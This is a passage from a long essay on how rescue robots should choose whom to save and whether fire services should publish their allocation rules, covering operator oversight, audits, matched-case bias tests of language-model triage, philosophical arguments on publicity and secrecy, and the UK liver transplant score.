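The robots also chose whom to look for first, by always going to the nearest unexplored office. This is an allocation rule, but the researchers hadn't included search order among the decisions a robot might hand over. None of the formulas took account of who the victims were, although the simulation showed older and younger adults. Handing back hard cases works only if the designers have recognised them, and a robot with these formulas could have to choose between an old man and a young woman without flagging the choice as sensitive.

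### What the delay costs

Verhagen acknowledges two drawbacks of the 2024 design. Operators need time to read the robot's explanations, and an overloaded or bored operator may miss a moral decision. The 2025 experiment found no difference in the share of victims rescued, but it was a poor test of delay because the researchers had made the tasks achievable, and most participants rescued everyone whichever robot they had. Six seconds of real time counted as a minute in the simulation, so half a minute of thought took five simulated minutes, a delay that could have led to deaths in a harder task.

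Smith and colleagues argue that some decisions have to happen within seconds, and that human oversight would delay them unacceptably. They also quote In the Moment's aim of building systems for "human-off-the-loop" decisions, which a machine makes without human supervision.

The earlier two-room example gives a rough idea of when asking an operator is worthwhile. Errors in the robot's survival estimates send it to the wrong room about 28% of the time, and each mistake loses 0.1 expected survivors, so an operator who corrected every mistake would save about 0.028 per fire. If the chance of survival in the better room falls by 0.05 a minute, waiting 34 seconds for the operator's answer cancels that gain. A real operator would do worse, because anyone who sees only the robot's readings will share its errors. Asking helps more when the operator has information the robot lacks, such as a neighbour's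 report of having just seen a child at a window.

The calculation counts only survivors, but Verhagen and colleagues want people to make these choices mainly so that someone can be held responsible for them. That accountability is worth some delay when the decision depends on values, such as whether to risk a firefighter for a victim who may already be dead. It is worth much less delay when two rooms differ only in their estimated survival chances. Responsibility also means little if the operator has no time to think. Twenty requests at half a minute each take ten minutes, and an operator who answers them all in one minute has probably just approved whatever the robot suggested.

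A fire service can avoid much of the delay by making the value choices before the fire. If it has already decided how to treat age, animals and group size, the robot can apply those decisions at once and ask the operator only about cases they don't cover. While it waits for an answer, it can start towards the room that scores highest and turn round if the operator objects within a few seconds. After that it should usually carry on, since Winfield's robot lost people by changing direction too often. *Multimodal Bayesian Network for Robust Assessment of Casualties in Autonomous Triage* (2025) describes a DARPA Triage Challenge system that is likewise intended to keep a human in the loop, with the software supporting expert responders instead of replacing them.

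Smoke, concrete and damaged radio masts will sometimes cut the robot off from its operator, so it also needs a rule for acting alone. McVay and colleagues list emergency back-up among the possible uses of matched systems, and it is probably the best one. A robot that lost contact could follow the incident commander's measured preference between searching further and staying with the casualties it had found. The service would have to leave merit and affiliation out of that profile, because nobody could overrule decisions based on them.

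## What exactly would have to be published?

A fire service that bars merit and affiliation from its robot's allocation rule can announce this in one sentence. Residents who wanted to check would need more than the sentence, and how much more depends on how the robot works. "Publish the algorithm" could mean releasing any of six things:

| What the service discloses | What it reveals | Who could use it |
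|---|---|---|
| Criteria in plain words | Which facts the service wants to count, such as age or chance of survival | Any resident |
| Priority weights and thresholds | How much each fact counts and where the cutoffs lie | Journalists, ethicists, residents with a little help |
| Source code | How the program combines the numbers | Programmers |
| Trained parameters and training data | What the system learned, and from which examples | Machine-learning specialists |
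| Test results by group | How often the system is wrong about children, women or wheelchair users | Residents' groups, regulators, other fire services |
| Logs of actual decisions | What the robot detected, estimated and did at one fire | Survivors, bereaved families, investigators |

*Public Scrutiny of Automated Decisions*, a report available on the New Zealand government's data website, has a similar list: policies, inputs and outputs, training data and source code.

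Training data can expose mistakes that nobody would find in the model's parameters. Anyone who read the labels in the British battlefield data would see that crawling counted as uninjured, but in the trained model that assumption is spread across many numbers. Real trauma records contain private medical details, though, so a service may be unable to publish them. Logs raise the same privacy problem, and they also leave out anyone the robot failed to detect, such as a toddler too small for a drone's size threshold.

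### Code without its numbers

In the two-room example, Room 1 holds an adult with a 0.9 chance of surviving if reached, and Room 2 holds an adult and a child with a 0.4 chance each. Suppose the fire service publishes the line of code that scores each room:

room score = sum of (chance of survival × priority weight)

The weights are in a separate settings file, which stays private. If children have a weight of 1, Room 2 scores 0.8 and the robot goes to Room 1. If the weight is 1.5, Room 2 scores 1.0 and the robot goes there instead. The published line is the same in both cases, and the service could change the weight overnight without editing that line.

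Publishing only the weight isn't enough either. A weight of 1.5 might multiply every child's chance, or it might apply only when two rooms tie. In the second case the robot would still go to Room 1.

Even the code and the weight together don't determine where the robot goes, because the survival chances come from a trained model. If that model was trained mostly on data from adults and estimates the child's chance at 0.3 instead of 0.4, Room 2 scores 0.3 × 1.5 + 0.4 = 0.85. The robot then goes to Room 1 despite the published priority for children, and only someone who could examine or test the model would find out why.

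The open-source software from In the Moment has the same division. The language model rates each option on an attribute, then a short calculation, described in Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*, picks the option whose rating is closest to a target. If treating one patient rates 0.9 on moral desert and treating another rates 0.3, the program picks the first patient when the target is 0.8 and the second when it is 0.2. Anyone can read the code, but predicting the choice also requires the target and the language model that produced the ratings.

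### The case against relying on source code

*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2016) argues that disclosing source code is often neither necessary nor sufficient to hold a computer system to account.

Publishing the source code is often insufficient because even experts struggle to predict what a program will do by reading it. Heartbleed, a security flaw that put most internet users at risk, went unnoticed for two years in code that anyone could read. With machine learning, the code shows only how the system learned, not the rule it ended up with. People can still wonder whether the published rule was the one used in their case.

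Random draws make this last worry worse. When a robot draws at random between two tied casualties, the draw is fair only if nobody can repeat it. An operator who secretly ran it up to ten times, stopping when the program picked his friend, would get that result 99.9% of the time, and it would look like an honest draw. Logs alone don't solve the problem, because someone can rewrite them. Kroll and his co-authors note that operators often send sensitive logs to a separate, restricted system for this reason.

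Code disclosure may often be unnecessary, because cryptography can prove some things about a secret rule. With a cryptographic commitment, a fire service would run its rule through a function that produces a short digital fingerprint, and publish the fingerprint before any fire. The fingerprint doesn't reveal the rule, but changing a single weight in the rule would change the fingerprint. After a disputed rescue, the service could show the rule to an investigator, who would check that it matched the published fingerprint. A zero-knowledge proof would let the service prove that a decision followed from the committed rule without showing the rule to anyone.

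Such proofs would be useful here. The argument that people would agree in advance to save the greater number works only if the operator fixes the rule before learning who is in each room, and a dated commitment is good evidence of that. But it wouldn't show that the rule is decent, as Kroll and colleagues accept, and a robot that put homeless people last at every fire would still pass.

Kroll's group also defends secrecy because tax cheats and smugglers could exploit a published rule. This reason is weaker for rescue, since an unconscious casualty can't exploit a rule. However, a caller who knew a control room's questions could exaggerate the symptoms.

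### Can outsiders check a rule without the code?

An obvious objection is that a fire service could publish any rule it liked, and outsiders who couldn't see inside the system would have to take its word that the system followed it. Kroll's group gives this objection some support by ranking black-box testing, in which the tester sees only the inputs and outputs, as the weakest way to examine software. Such testing covers a tiny share of the possible inputs and tells the tester little about why two cases came out differently.

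Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) reach a similar conclusion about AI in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. Auditors who can examine a model's parameters and internal workings can test it with stronger attacks, interpret it more thoroughly and retrain it to see what changes. The developer's code, documentation and data help them further.

Kim (2017) raises a different objection to Kroll's proposals in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*. Bias often comes from society rather than the code, so no technical guarantee about the program can ensure a fair result. The drone based in the city centre could provably follow its rule on every flight and still reach older people last, so someone would have to check whom it found.

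The reply is convincing against a service that publishes only a plain-language rule. But it doesn't follow that everyone needs the code, because a few competent outsiders with full access could check the rule on everyone's behalf. If the ranker is a trained model, they would need its parameters at least as much as its code.

### Rules that nobody wrote

The START triage protocol fits on a card because people wrote it as a handful of questions. A learned ranker gets its rule from training, which adjusts millions or billions of parameters until the system's output fits the examples. Usually no single parameter stands for "children first". Age might affect the ranking through a combination of body size, voice and breathing rate, and it might matter less in the dark, when the camera captures little. An engineer could describe the usual pattern in a sentence, but that sentence would be wrong about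 some casualties, and the parameters may be the only complete statement of the rule.

Kroll (2018), in *The fallacy of inscrutability*, disputes the idea that such software makes important decisions impossible to understand. The earlier paper argues that using a system nobody can interpret is itself a design decision, so a fire service that bought one would be responsible for its obscurity.

Some systems are partly open. Rusiecki and colleagues published the structure of Carnegie Mellon's Bayesian network and the ranges behind its probabilities, but not the full tables. The detectors that feed the network give it only their predictions, not their internal details. A reader can therefore follow how the network reaches an answer but can't reproduce its answer for a given casualty.

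### Testing with matched cases

Matched cases, which differ in only one detail, can expose part of an unwritten rule. In the two-room example, a tester could keep both adults' chances fixed, vary the child's, and note when the robot switches rooms. If children have no priority, it switches when the child's chance passes 0.5, because 0.5 plus the 0.4 of the adult in the same room equals the other adult's 0.9. If it switches at one third, the tester can work out, without opening the settings file, that the child's private weight is 0.5 ÷ (1/3) = 1.5.

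*Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (Aljohani, Ho and colleagues, 2026) used matched cases to test models that anyone can download. The models assigned an urgency level from 1 to 5 to each of 352 records of children in an emergency department. The researchers instructed them to judge by clinical condition and ignore race, language, insurance, housing and similar facts, then added one such fact at a time. Adding race or language changed the level in 4.6% of cases for the best model, which the team had trained for this task, and in 52.8% for GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model. If a hospital used one of these models and published those instructions as its criteria, it would be describing a rule its system didn't follow.

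The best model seems to have reacted partly to having an extra line of text, so not every change was a sign of prejudice. Adding that the child spoke English changed its answer in 6.3% of cases, slightly more often than adding that the family needed an interpreter (5.4%). More worrying for disaster work, the same model rated 10.5% of cases as less urgent when a night or weekend surge in patients was mentioned. Every mass casualty incident is a surge, and if a system downgrades only some casualties because of it, their order changes for no medical reason.

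In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews (2026) made 9,346 pairs of adult cases that differed only in the patient's sex and first name. Five language models assigned the two patients different urgency levels in 9.9% to 43.8% of pairs, depending on the model. DeepSeek-V3.1 did so in 12% of pairs, and in those it rated the woman less urgent about twice as often as the man. For chest pain, the woman was rated less urgent in 91 pairs and the man in 10.

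Publishing results by group would not have revealed this. The shares of women and men that DeepSeek placed in the two most urgent levels differed by only 2.4 percentage points. Within each level, the shares of women and men who needed admission to hospital differed by no more than 1.3 points. A service could truthfully publish both figures while women with chest pain waited longer than men with the same readings.

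The overall rates at which the models changed their answers are less reliable than the direction of the changes. When Young and Matthews removed names, ages and sex, the two cases in each pair should have become practically identical, but DeepSeek gave them different levels 11.9% of the time and Nemotron-3-Super did so 63.5% of the time. Those models probably give inconsistent answers to the same patient, which is a serious fault but not the same as sex bias. DeepSeek's tilt against women disappeared when the details were removed, so that finding looks real. Young and Matthews repeated identical cases with only one model, Gemini-3-Flash, whose answer changed in 2 of 499. Aljohani and colleagues first ran every model five times and dropped one that gave the same answer each time in fewer than 4% of cases. Anyone testing a rescue robot should also check first that it answers identical cases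 consistently.

Matched cases can't cover everything, but a designer can make the ranking much easier to verify by separating it from the image recognition. The nine findings in Carnegie Mellon's network can combine in just under 7,000 ways. A computer could test a ranking rule that used only those findings on every combination, but it couldn't test a rule that used camera images on every possible image.

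### What developers publish now

START is fully public. Rusiecki and colleagues cite a version that a hospital in Newport Beach, California, published in 1994, and ambulance agencies print the thresholds in their own manuals. De Koning and Jamshidnejad also printed all their search rules.

RoboScout is at the other end. Herschbach reports that its leader, Derek Paley, calls the inference engine behind its evacuation priorities the team's "core IP" (intellectual property). DARPA's published definitions state which casualties should come first, but they don't show how the engine decides whether a person fits a definition or how it orders people with the same priority.

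Control rooms have used proprietary rules for years. Priority Dispatch Corp's *Executive Summary* (2018) describes protocols for medical, fire and police calls, used in 46 countries and protected by copyright and more than 50 patents. Only licensed users may access the protocols. Patents are public documents, but they don't have to contain the current questions or the codes that follow from each answer.

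A public agency can still publish its own part. In California, Inland Counties Emergency Medical Agency's *Medical Priority Dispatch Minimum Response Assignments for Emergency Medical Dispatch (EMD) Categories* (2025) lists the response that each category of medical call receives. A resident can look up the response for a category, but not every step that leads from a caller's answers to that category.

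Developers have a reasonable claim to keep some methods private, such as a new way of measuring a pulse from video. Their claim is much weaker for a weighting that counts one child as one and a half adults, because the weighting isn't an invention and the fire service should be choosing it.

### Does an open, simple rule cost accuracy?

If a secret or unexplainable system saved many more people than an open one, requiring openness would lead to more deaths. *Covid-19 triage in the emergency department 2.0* (Bartenschlager, Grieger and colleagues, 2023) is one of the few direct comparisons. It used records of 3,543 COVID-19 patients, mostly from German hospitals, to test how well different methods predicted whether each patient would go home, to an ordinary ward or to intensive care.

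| Method | Can a reader follow it? | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Published decision tree, suggested as a guideline for German emergency departments | Yes | 27% |
| The same tree with a points score added | Yes | about 51% |
| Machine learning first, then a points-based tree for doctors | Partly | about 73% |
| Machine learning alone | No | up to 78% |

The gap between 27% and 78% partly reflects the mix of patients. Because 2,454 of them went to a ward, a rule that assigned everyone to a ward would have been right 69% of the time, but would have missed everyone who needed intensive care. The published tree did badly largely because it correctly classified only about 15% of the ward patients. It correctly classified a much larger share of the people who could go home, but the records contained just 124 of them because the registry mainly covered people admitted to hospital.

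Intensive care is a better test, because missing those patients is dangerous. Of the 965 intensive-care patients, the points score found 43% and the mixed method found 72%, so the points score missed about 280 more people.

It is unclear how much of the accuracy gap between the tree and the machine-learning models comes from the tree's openness. Adding points and no longer sending symptom-free patients straight home nearly doubled the tree's accuracy, and readers can still follow every step, such as adding one point for being male and four for being over 76. The researchers took those points from earlier medical studies, whereas the machine-learning models learned from the patient data. A simple score fitted to the same data might have closed more of the gap, but the researchers didn't test one.

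A complicated model can also be public. A hospital could release the model's parameters and let others test it, even though few people would understand the parameters. Bartenschlager and colleagues couldn't publish their patient data because it was sensitive, but the same restriction would have applied if they had fitted a simple rule to the data.

The study also tested only how well each method predicted outcomes, not how many lives it would save, even in a second version that added death as a fourth outcome. German doctors hadn't yet had to ration care at the time. The results are a reason to test simple rules against learned ones before buying either, but they can't show how many more people would die at a fire if the system used a published rule.

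### Audit by a trusted body

A middle course is to give an independent auditor the code, parameters, training data and logs, and publish what the auditor finds. A duty of confidentiality would protect the developer's trade secrets and the casualties' privacy. The auditor could also run matched cases that the developer had never seen, so the developer could not tune the system to pass them.

Residents could judge such an audit only if they knew how thorough it was. Casper and colleagues therefore want auditors to disclose what access they had and which methods they used. A finding of "no evidence of bias" means much more from an auditor who examined the model and ran thousands of pairs than from one who sent the system 50 questions.

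An audit also covers only the version the auditor examined. RoboScout's team retrained its models overnight during the final, so an audit finished that evening would not have covered the system that ran the next morning. A digital fingerprint of the approved version would let the fire service confirm that its robots were still running it, and any update could be tested on a fixed set of cases before release.

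The main weakness of an audit is that the public has to trust the auditor, who may depend on the developer for fees or on the fire service for future work. Giving a second team the same access would help, as would publishing old test cases once the auditor had replaced them. But even an excellent auditor could confirm only that a robot gives children a weight of 1.5, not that 1.5 is the right weight. Residents can argue about that only if they know the figure, so the criteria, weights and thresholds would have to be public even if everything else stayed confidential.

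## Do people have a right to know the rule that may decide their rescue?

A right to know the rescue rule needs a justification beyond the fact that residents can't argue about a priority weight they have never seen. They can't argue about the fire station's alarm code either, and nobody thinks they have a right to know it.

### Kant's test

In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant held that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if the policy behind it is incompatible with being made public. One of his examples is a large state that plans to take over a small neighbour because the neighbour's land divides its own. If the large state announced this policy, the small states would unite against it and the plan would fail. Kant took that as a sign that the policy is unjust.

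Suppose a fire service secretly gives its donors a priority weight of 1.2. If residents found out, they would protest and the city council would probably cancel the weight. The policy fails Kant's test because it works only while it stays hidden.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) explains why the test can't settle much alone. An unjust policy can pass it, because someone powerful enough can announce the policy and carry it out despite opposition. A city could declare that its robots put homeless people last, and homeless people might be too few to stop it. The test also seems to condemn innocent secrets. If police announced the date of a raid on the local mafia, they would find nobody there, but that doesn't make the raid unjust. The result also depends on how generally the policy is worded, and Kant doesn't say how general it should be. Police could publish a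 policy of raiding criminal gangs without warning and still carry it out, but they couldn't do the same with a plan to raid the mafia on Tuesday.

The philosopher David Luban suggests a narrower version, in which the fact that publicity would defeat a policy counts against it only when the people who would defeat it have good moral grounds. Mafiosi who stay away on Tuesday have no such grounds, but residents who object to donors buying priority do. This version is much more useful for rescue rules because it distinguishes between keeping secrets from cheats or attackers and keeping them from people with a fair complaint.

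### Rawls's public rules

John Rawls asked for more than Kant did. He thought everyone who takes part in an institution should know its rules as well as if they had agreed to them, and should know that the others know them too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy divides this publicity condition into three requirements. Principles of justice must not depend on anyone's ignorance of them. People must be able to use facts they can obtain to work out what the principles demand. They must also be able to tell whether others comply, at least overall, just as we can tell whether people mostly avoid littering without watching each of them.

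Rawls meant this for the principles behind a society's main institutions, so it applies to a rescue robot only by analogy. A weight of 1.5 for children would meet the second requirement, but the complete lives system wouldn't, because its curve has no numbers. A rule that ranked people by how happy they would be if rescued would also fail, since nobody can measure that. Checking compliance overall suits rescue well, because residents can compare how often a robot reaches people in different districts even though they can't review every decision it makes in a fire.

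G. A. Cohen objected that justice often requires only a good-faith effort. In Britain during the Second World War, people expected one another to "do their bit", although nobody could have said exactly how much that was. Rawls's defenders can reply that vagueness is tolerable when what people give up is small compared with the benefit. As the sacrifice grows, people have a greater need to know what the rule demands and whether others are following it. The sacrifice is large when a robot leaves a man behind to save two other people, because he loses as much as either of them gains.

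### Accountability for reasonableness

Neither philosopher tells a fire service what to do when residents know the rule and still disagree about it. Norman Daniels, an ethicist, and James Sabin, a psychiatrist, developed a procedure for this problem in health care, where insurers and public health systems have to decide which treatments to fund. Daniels (2000), in *Accountability for reasonableness*, an editorial in the BMJ, argues that people can agree on a fair process more easily than on principles. Daniels and Sabin (2008), in *Accountability for reasonableness*, an update for the same journal, set out four conditions, which a fire service could apply like this:

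| Condition | What it requires | Example for a rescue robot |
|---|---|---|
| Publicity | Everyone can see the grounds for a decision | Publish the weight for children and the reason for it |
| Relevance | The reasons are ones that the people affected can agree are relevant | Defend the use of survival chances, and drop the weight for donors |
| Revision | New evidence or arguments can change the decision | Hear a complaint from wheelchair users and correct the rule if they are right |
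| Enforcement | Someone ensures that the other three conditions hold | Let a regulator suspend a robot whose rule is still secret |

*Priority setting in developing countries health care institutions*, a study of a Ugandan hospital, states the first condition as "justice cannot abide secrets where people's well being is concerned". The condition covers reasons as well as decisions, and the reasons matter a great deal in rescue. If a service publishes a weight of 1.5 for children without explaining it, nobody can tell whether it rests on life-years or fair innings, and these can favour different people.

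A resident who thinks 1.5 is too high could still accept that the service had the authority to choose it. *From General Principles to Procedural Values*, which applies the framework to digital health, compares this to accepting a "not guilty" verdict after a fair trial while believing the defendant did it. But a fair process can adopt a bad rule, so Daniels and Sabin also require decisions to respect wider limits of justice, including a ban on discrimination. Under those limits, a majority that followed all four steps still couldn't put homeless people last.

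Daniels and Sabin report that health systems in Canada, the United Kingdom, New Zealand and Sweden use the framework, and *Accountability for reasonableness and criteria for admission, triage and discharge* applies it to intensive care. But a patient whose insurer refuses a drug may have weeks to appeal, while someone trapped under a collapsed ceiling may have four minutes and not know that a robot has turned away.

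### Consent before the fire

Patients can normally refuse treatment, and doctors who override them act paternalistically. In Robohub's *An ethical dilemma* (2014), the philosopher Jason Millar extends this reasoning to driverless cars. In his example, a child trips at the mouth of a tunnel, and the car must either hit the child or swerve into the wall and kill its passenger. Millar compares the choice to an end-of-life decision and thinks the passenger should make it instead of the designer.

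Rescue robots can't use his solution. A casualty may be unconscious, and even if everyone in the building could answer, their answers would conflict, because rescuing one person may mean losing another. Emergency doctors can presume that an unconscious patient would agree to treatment because it is meant to help that patient, but that reason doesn't apply to a casualty the robot leaves behind to help someone else.

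The only good time to object is before an emergency, while residents are safe and don't know who will need help, so the service has to publish the rule before using it. Publication lets someone read the rule and complain on behalf of those who don't. It doesn't amount to consent, because most people will never read the rule and no one can opt out of the city's fire service.

Hypothetical consent could justify saving the greater number without telling people the rule, but only if the designer is right that they would have agreed to it, and designers overlook things. Unless a housebound woman who lives alone knows the rule, she can't point out that she loses more from it than she gains, and the service may never think to compensate her.

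Millar accepts that designers can't consult people about every setting, and that how serious a choice is should decide when they must. A weight that may determine who dies is clearly serious enough to require consultation. Less obvious settings, such as where to base a drone, can be serious too.

### The case for keeping a good rule quiet

Henry Sidgwick made the best-known argument for secrecy in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874). He was a utilitarian, so he judged actions by their effect on everyone's happiness. He concluded that it may sometimes be right to do in secret what would be wrong to do openly, because publicity itself would do harm. People might misunderstand a complicated rule, stretch its exceptions or lose respect for simpler rules that work well.

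Pets provide a realistic example. Suppose a fire service has good reasons to send its robots to people first and animals last. When owners don't know this, 20% of those with a dog inside run back for it, and 5% of those who run back die. Over 1,000 such fires, 10 owners die. If the service announces the rule and the share who run back doubles, 20 die. The announcement causes ten more deaths, so someone who cares only about saving lives seems bound to keep the rule secret.

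Sidgwick thought that secrecy can make an action right, and he suggested that this opinion should itself stay fairly secret. He also thought it was very rare that a conscientious person could safely make a private exception to a generally useful rule. He admitted that ordinary people reject the idea of a hidden morality and have good utilitarian reasons to do so. Public disapproval can't restrain bad conduct that nobody knows about, and people who conceal what they do tend to become less truthful.

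De Lazari-Radek and Singer still defend the argument in *Secrecy in consequentialism*, accepting Sidgwick's conclusion as an implication of judging acts by their results. Brad Hooker, whom they criticise, replied in *Publicity in morality* (2010). He judges moral rules by their results, but also holds that a rule must be fit for people to know, teach and use in justifying themselves to one another.

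Bernard Williams called Sidgwick's position "Government House utilitarianism", after the residences of colonial governors. In his essay in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), he asks where in society the people who do the utilitarian calculations would be. If they run the government and the public doesn't share their outlook, they must either ignore the public's demands or arrange things so that the public makes none. Williams considers both manipulative, and thinks such a government would very probably need coercion or severe political restrictions to survive.

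One undisclosed rule about dogs falls far short of that. But Williams's criticism does apply to what the service would have to do to keep the rule secret. When a resident asks at a public meeting whether the robots will fetch her dog, the fire chief has to dodge the question or lie.

The secret would also be hard to keep, so a fire service shouldn't rely on Sidgwick's argument, even though it is valid for secrets that are kept. Sidgwick was thinking mostly of individuals making rare exceptions, whereas software applies the same rule at every fire, and engineers, trainers and crews all know it. If 50 people know the rule and each has a 2% chance of revealing it in a given year, the chance that it comes out within a year is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. Within three years it is about 95%. Owners would then know that the robots leave dogs behind and that the chief had misled them. A service that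 expected the rule to come out could announce it together with advice on getting animals out early, and station someone at the door.

### Protecting the belief that life is beyond price

In *Tragic Choices* (1978), Guido Calabresi and Philip Bobbitt give a different reason for obscurity. They claim that when every option sacrifices some fundamental value, societies sometimes obscure how they choose, to protect the belief that life is beyond price. The book's cases include kidney dialysis machines, military service in wartime and permission to have children, according to *Gordon Tullock on avoiding difficult decisions about saving lives*.

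Fire services already benefit from this kind of obscurity. A council that closes a fire station accepts that a few more people will probably die, but nobody can tell from the budget who they will be, and crews can still say truthfully that they try to save everyone. Publishing weights such as "adult 1, child 1.5" would make that harder to say. Calabresi counts people's outrage at seeing a price on life as a real cost, which he calls an "external moral cost", according to an article on his later work in The New York Review of Books. The belief that life is priceless may also save lives, because a public that holds it will pay for a night-long search that looks wasteful on paper. That public might stop paying once it got used to seeing people as numbers.

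This is a better argument for secrecy than Sidgwick's because it doesn't require the public to misunderstand anything, but it is weaker for machines than for people. A commander can choose between two rooms without putting a number on anyone, whereas a program that weights children has to store the weight or learn something equivalent, which somebody can read or test. Secrecy would then protect the belief only among people who can't see the settings, including everyone the robot might leave behind.

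Secrecy also harms different people from the ones it comforts. Most residents will never need a robot to rescue them and can enjoy believing that nobody ranks lives, while the people near the bottom of the ranking never get the chance to object. Publishing the rule may not weaken that belief much anyway. START is already public and includes explicit instructions for medics to leave some people untreated, although few residents have read it.

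These arguments support a right to know the criteria, the weights and the reasons for them, but not every detail. Practical objections to publishing are stronger for some details than for others.

### Gaming

A person can game a rule only if they know it, control something it measures and have time to act, so an unconscious casualty cannot game one.

A conscious casualty who knew the rule could try to exploit it. START tags anyone who can walk as green, so a man with a broken wrist might stay on the ground in the hope of getting a higher-priority yellow tag. Under DARPA's definitions, lying still and silent would give him top priority if the robot realised he was alive, but the lowest if it took him for dead. In a burning building, he would also have to stay in the smoke while he pretended. Few people would risk this, and a robot that measured his pulse and checked him again later might detect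 the pretence.

Bystanders have more scope to lie. If children get extra weight, a neighbour can say that a child sleeps in the back bedroom when the tenant is 30. If people come strictly before animals, a pet owner can say that her baby is inside when it is her cat. Either lie could kill someone in another room. But people already expect rescuers to favour children over adults and babies over cats, so they could think of these lies without a published rule.

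The risk that people will exploit a published rule is most serious with callers to a dispatch centre. Suppose 20 of 100 callers have the most urgent kind of emergency and ten crews are free. If everyone is truthful, all ten crews go to those callers. If one in ten of the other 80 exaggerates enough to get the same code, 28 callers share it, and crews sent to them at random will reach only about seven of the 20 most urgent callers. A centre could publish the response for each category and keep the exact wording of its questions private. That secrecy passes Luban's version of Kant's test, because callers who exaggerate have no good grounds for defeating the rule.

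### Loss of trust

Daniels and Sabin think people find decisions that affect them more acceptable when the reasons for them are public. If so, publishing a fire service's rule might increase residents' trust in its robots, rather than reduce it as the service might fear. *Does accountability for reasonableness work?* describes this view and sets out a plan for studying how English health commissioners make decisions, but gives no results.

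Alaieri (2018), in *Ethics in Social Autonomous Robots*, likewise argues that people won't trust a robot that makes ethical decisions in mysterious ways. He analysed hundreds of comments from public forums, including comments on the Moral Machine. The commenters were self-selected, and their comments don't show how their trust changes when they learn a machine's rule.

Two of the experiments described earlier come closer to testing the effect of disclosure, though neither compared a disclosed rule with a hidden one. Smith and colleagues found that people trusted a triage system more when they agreed with its choice. In Verhagen's firefighting simulation, hearing about the consequences of each option made people rely on the robot less, which may be an improvement for morally sensitive decisions.

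Smith's result suggests that disclosure could move trust either way, depending on how popular the rule is. As a rough illustration, suppose 55% of people who agree with a rule would rate the system highly, against 40% of those who disagree. If a is the share who agree, then:

share giving a high rating after disclosure = 0.40 + 0.15a

If 50% of people would have rated the system highly without knowing its rule, disclosing the rule raises that share only when more than two-thirds of people agree with the rule. In the Texas forum, 87% supported ranking by survival and 10% supported a lottery. At those levels of agreement, disclosing a survival rule would raise the share to about 53%, and disclosing a lottery would lower it to about 42%. The participants in Smith's study reacted to single choices, not to a published policy, so the real effects could be larger or smaller.

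Publishing a rule may reduce trust, but that isn't always a reason to keep it secret. If residents lose confidence because they learn that donors are rescued first, their distrust is justified and the service should change the rule. A good rule that frightens people is a harder case, because someone who distrusts a robot may hide from it in a fire. Explaining the rule's results might help, such as how many more people it saves over 100 fires.

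### Distress

A man with severe heart disease may be upset to learn that a rule based on survival chances will tend to rank him low. A widow may be upset to learn that a robot detected her husband and went to another room. Such distress is a reason for the service to take care in how it tells people. It can publish a general rule without sending anyone a personal score, and it can let bereaved relatives decide whether to see the robot's log.

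Not knowing the rule can also be distressing. A widow who knows only that the robot went elsewhere may wonder whether her husband's age or address counted against him, and a public rule could at least show that they did not. The man with heart disease may prefer bad news that he can act on, by fitting a better alarm or moving to a lower floor.

Officials may find publication distressing as well. The article on Tullock, an economist who reviewed *Tragic Choices* in 1979, says he believed people don't want to face scarcity. That explains why a committee might prefer not to write a weight down. But the committee's discomfort is a poor excuse, because the person in the other room may lose far more.

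### Commercial secrecy

Developers may argue that without secrecy they couldn't recover the cost of inventing better systems, so fewer would be invented and fewer people would survive. That may justify hiding a new sensing method. But a rival that learns the weights one city uses to rank lives gains nothing it couldn't have made up itself, and the next city may choose different weights.

Delaying disclosure can protect some of the rest. Public bodies often withhold competing bids until they have chosen a supplier, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, and then release them. A fire service could do the same, telling bidders from the start that it will publish the winner's criteria and weights. Some firms might charge more or decline to bid, and the service should weigh this against the value of a rule that residents can challenge.

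Requiring services to publish their decision rules can also lead them to hide how they decide. Officials who know that outsiders may read their documents sometimes write less down and settle awkward matters in conversation. Similarly, a service that has to publish its weights might buy a learned system with no explicit weights to publish, or let commanders adjust priorities by radio. Publishing how the robots perform for different groups would make such evasion less useful.

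### Enemies and attackers

An arsonist who knows that robots go to the largest group could set one fire to draw them away from another fire. On a battlefield, an enemy could wait beside the wounded people whom the rule ranks first. Such attackers have no fair complaint against the rule, so hiding details of it from them isn't suspect in itself.

A service mostly needs to hide its routes, staging points, radio channels and methods for spotting decoys. Like the police, it can publish its policy and keep the details of each operation secret. The published policy can also make the robot less predictable. If two sites have 0.90 and 0.88 expected survivors, choosing between them at random lowers the expected number of survivors by only 0.01, and an attacker who knows the rule will guess wrong half the time. If the scores are 0.90 and 0.30, a random choice loses 0.30 survivors on average, which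 is far too much. But when one site is so much better, an attacker hardly needs a published rule to guess where rescuers will go.

It is harder to decide whether military rules should be public, because the criteria can be useful to an opponent. GuardianTwin, the evacuation planner described earlier, can rank soldiers by how soon they will be fit to fight again. An enemy who knew an army was using that setting would learn that the army was short of troops. But the army's own soldiers have strong reason to want to know that a serious wound may put them last, and the army can't tell all of them without the enemy finding out.

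In American law, an agency gives a "Glomar response" when it refuses to confirm or deny that a document exists. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this practice is compatible with publicity if the public can debate the permitted grounds for refusing and someone checks how the agency uses them. An army could likewise announce that it keeps some evacuation settings secret, explain why, let a legislative committee with security clearance inspect them, and publish them once the operation is over.

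## What happened when allocation rules were published or kept secret?

The cases here come from medicine, where health services have both published and hidden their rules for rationing care. There seems to be no comparable record for rescue robots, since none is known to have chosen between people in a real emergency.

### Britain's liver score

On 20 March 2018, NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that allocates donated organs in the UK, introduced a Transplant Benefit Score for livers from donors who had died after a brain injury. Before then, according to Allen, Taylor and colleagues, in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, livers went to transplant centres by region, and within each centre by patients' estimated need. Now, when a liver becomes available, a computer calculates a score for most of the adults on the national list who could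 receive it:

score = predicted survival with this liver − predicted survival without a transplant

The person with the highest score gets the offer, though their doctors can turn it down. An expected-lives rule for a robot involves the same subtraction when it accounts for people who might survive without help.

The trouble was how far ahead the score looked. As the British Liver Trust, a charity, explains, it compares people's prospects over the next five years only. Any life gained after that adds nothing, as this invented example shows:

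| Patient | Years without a transplant | Years with one | Full gain | Gain within five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 30 | 3 | 40 | 37 | 2 |
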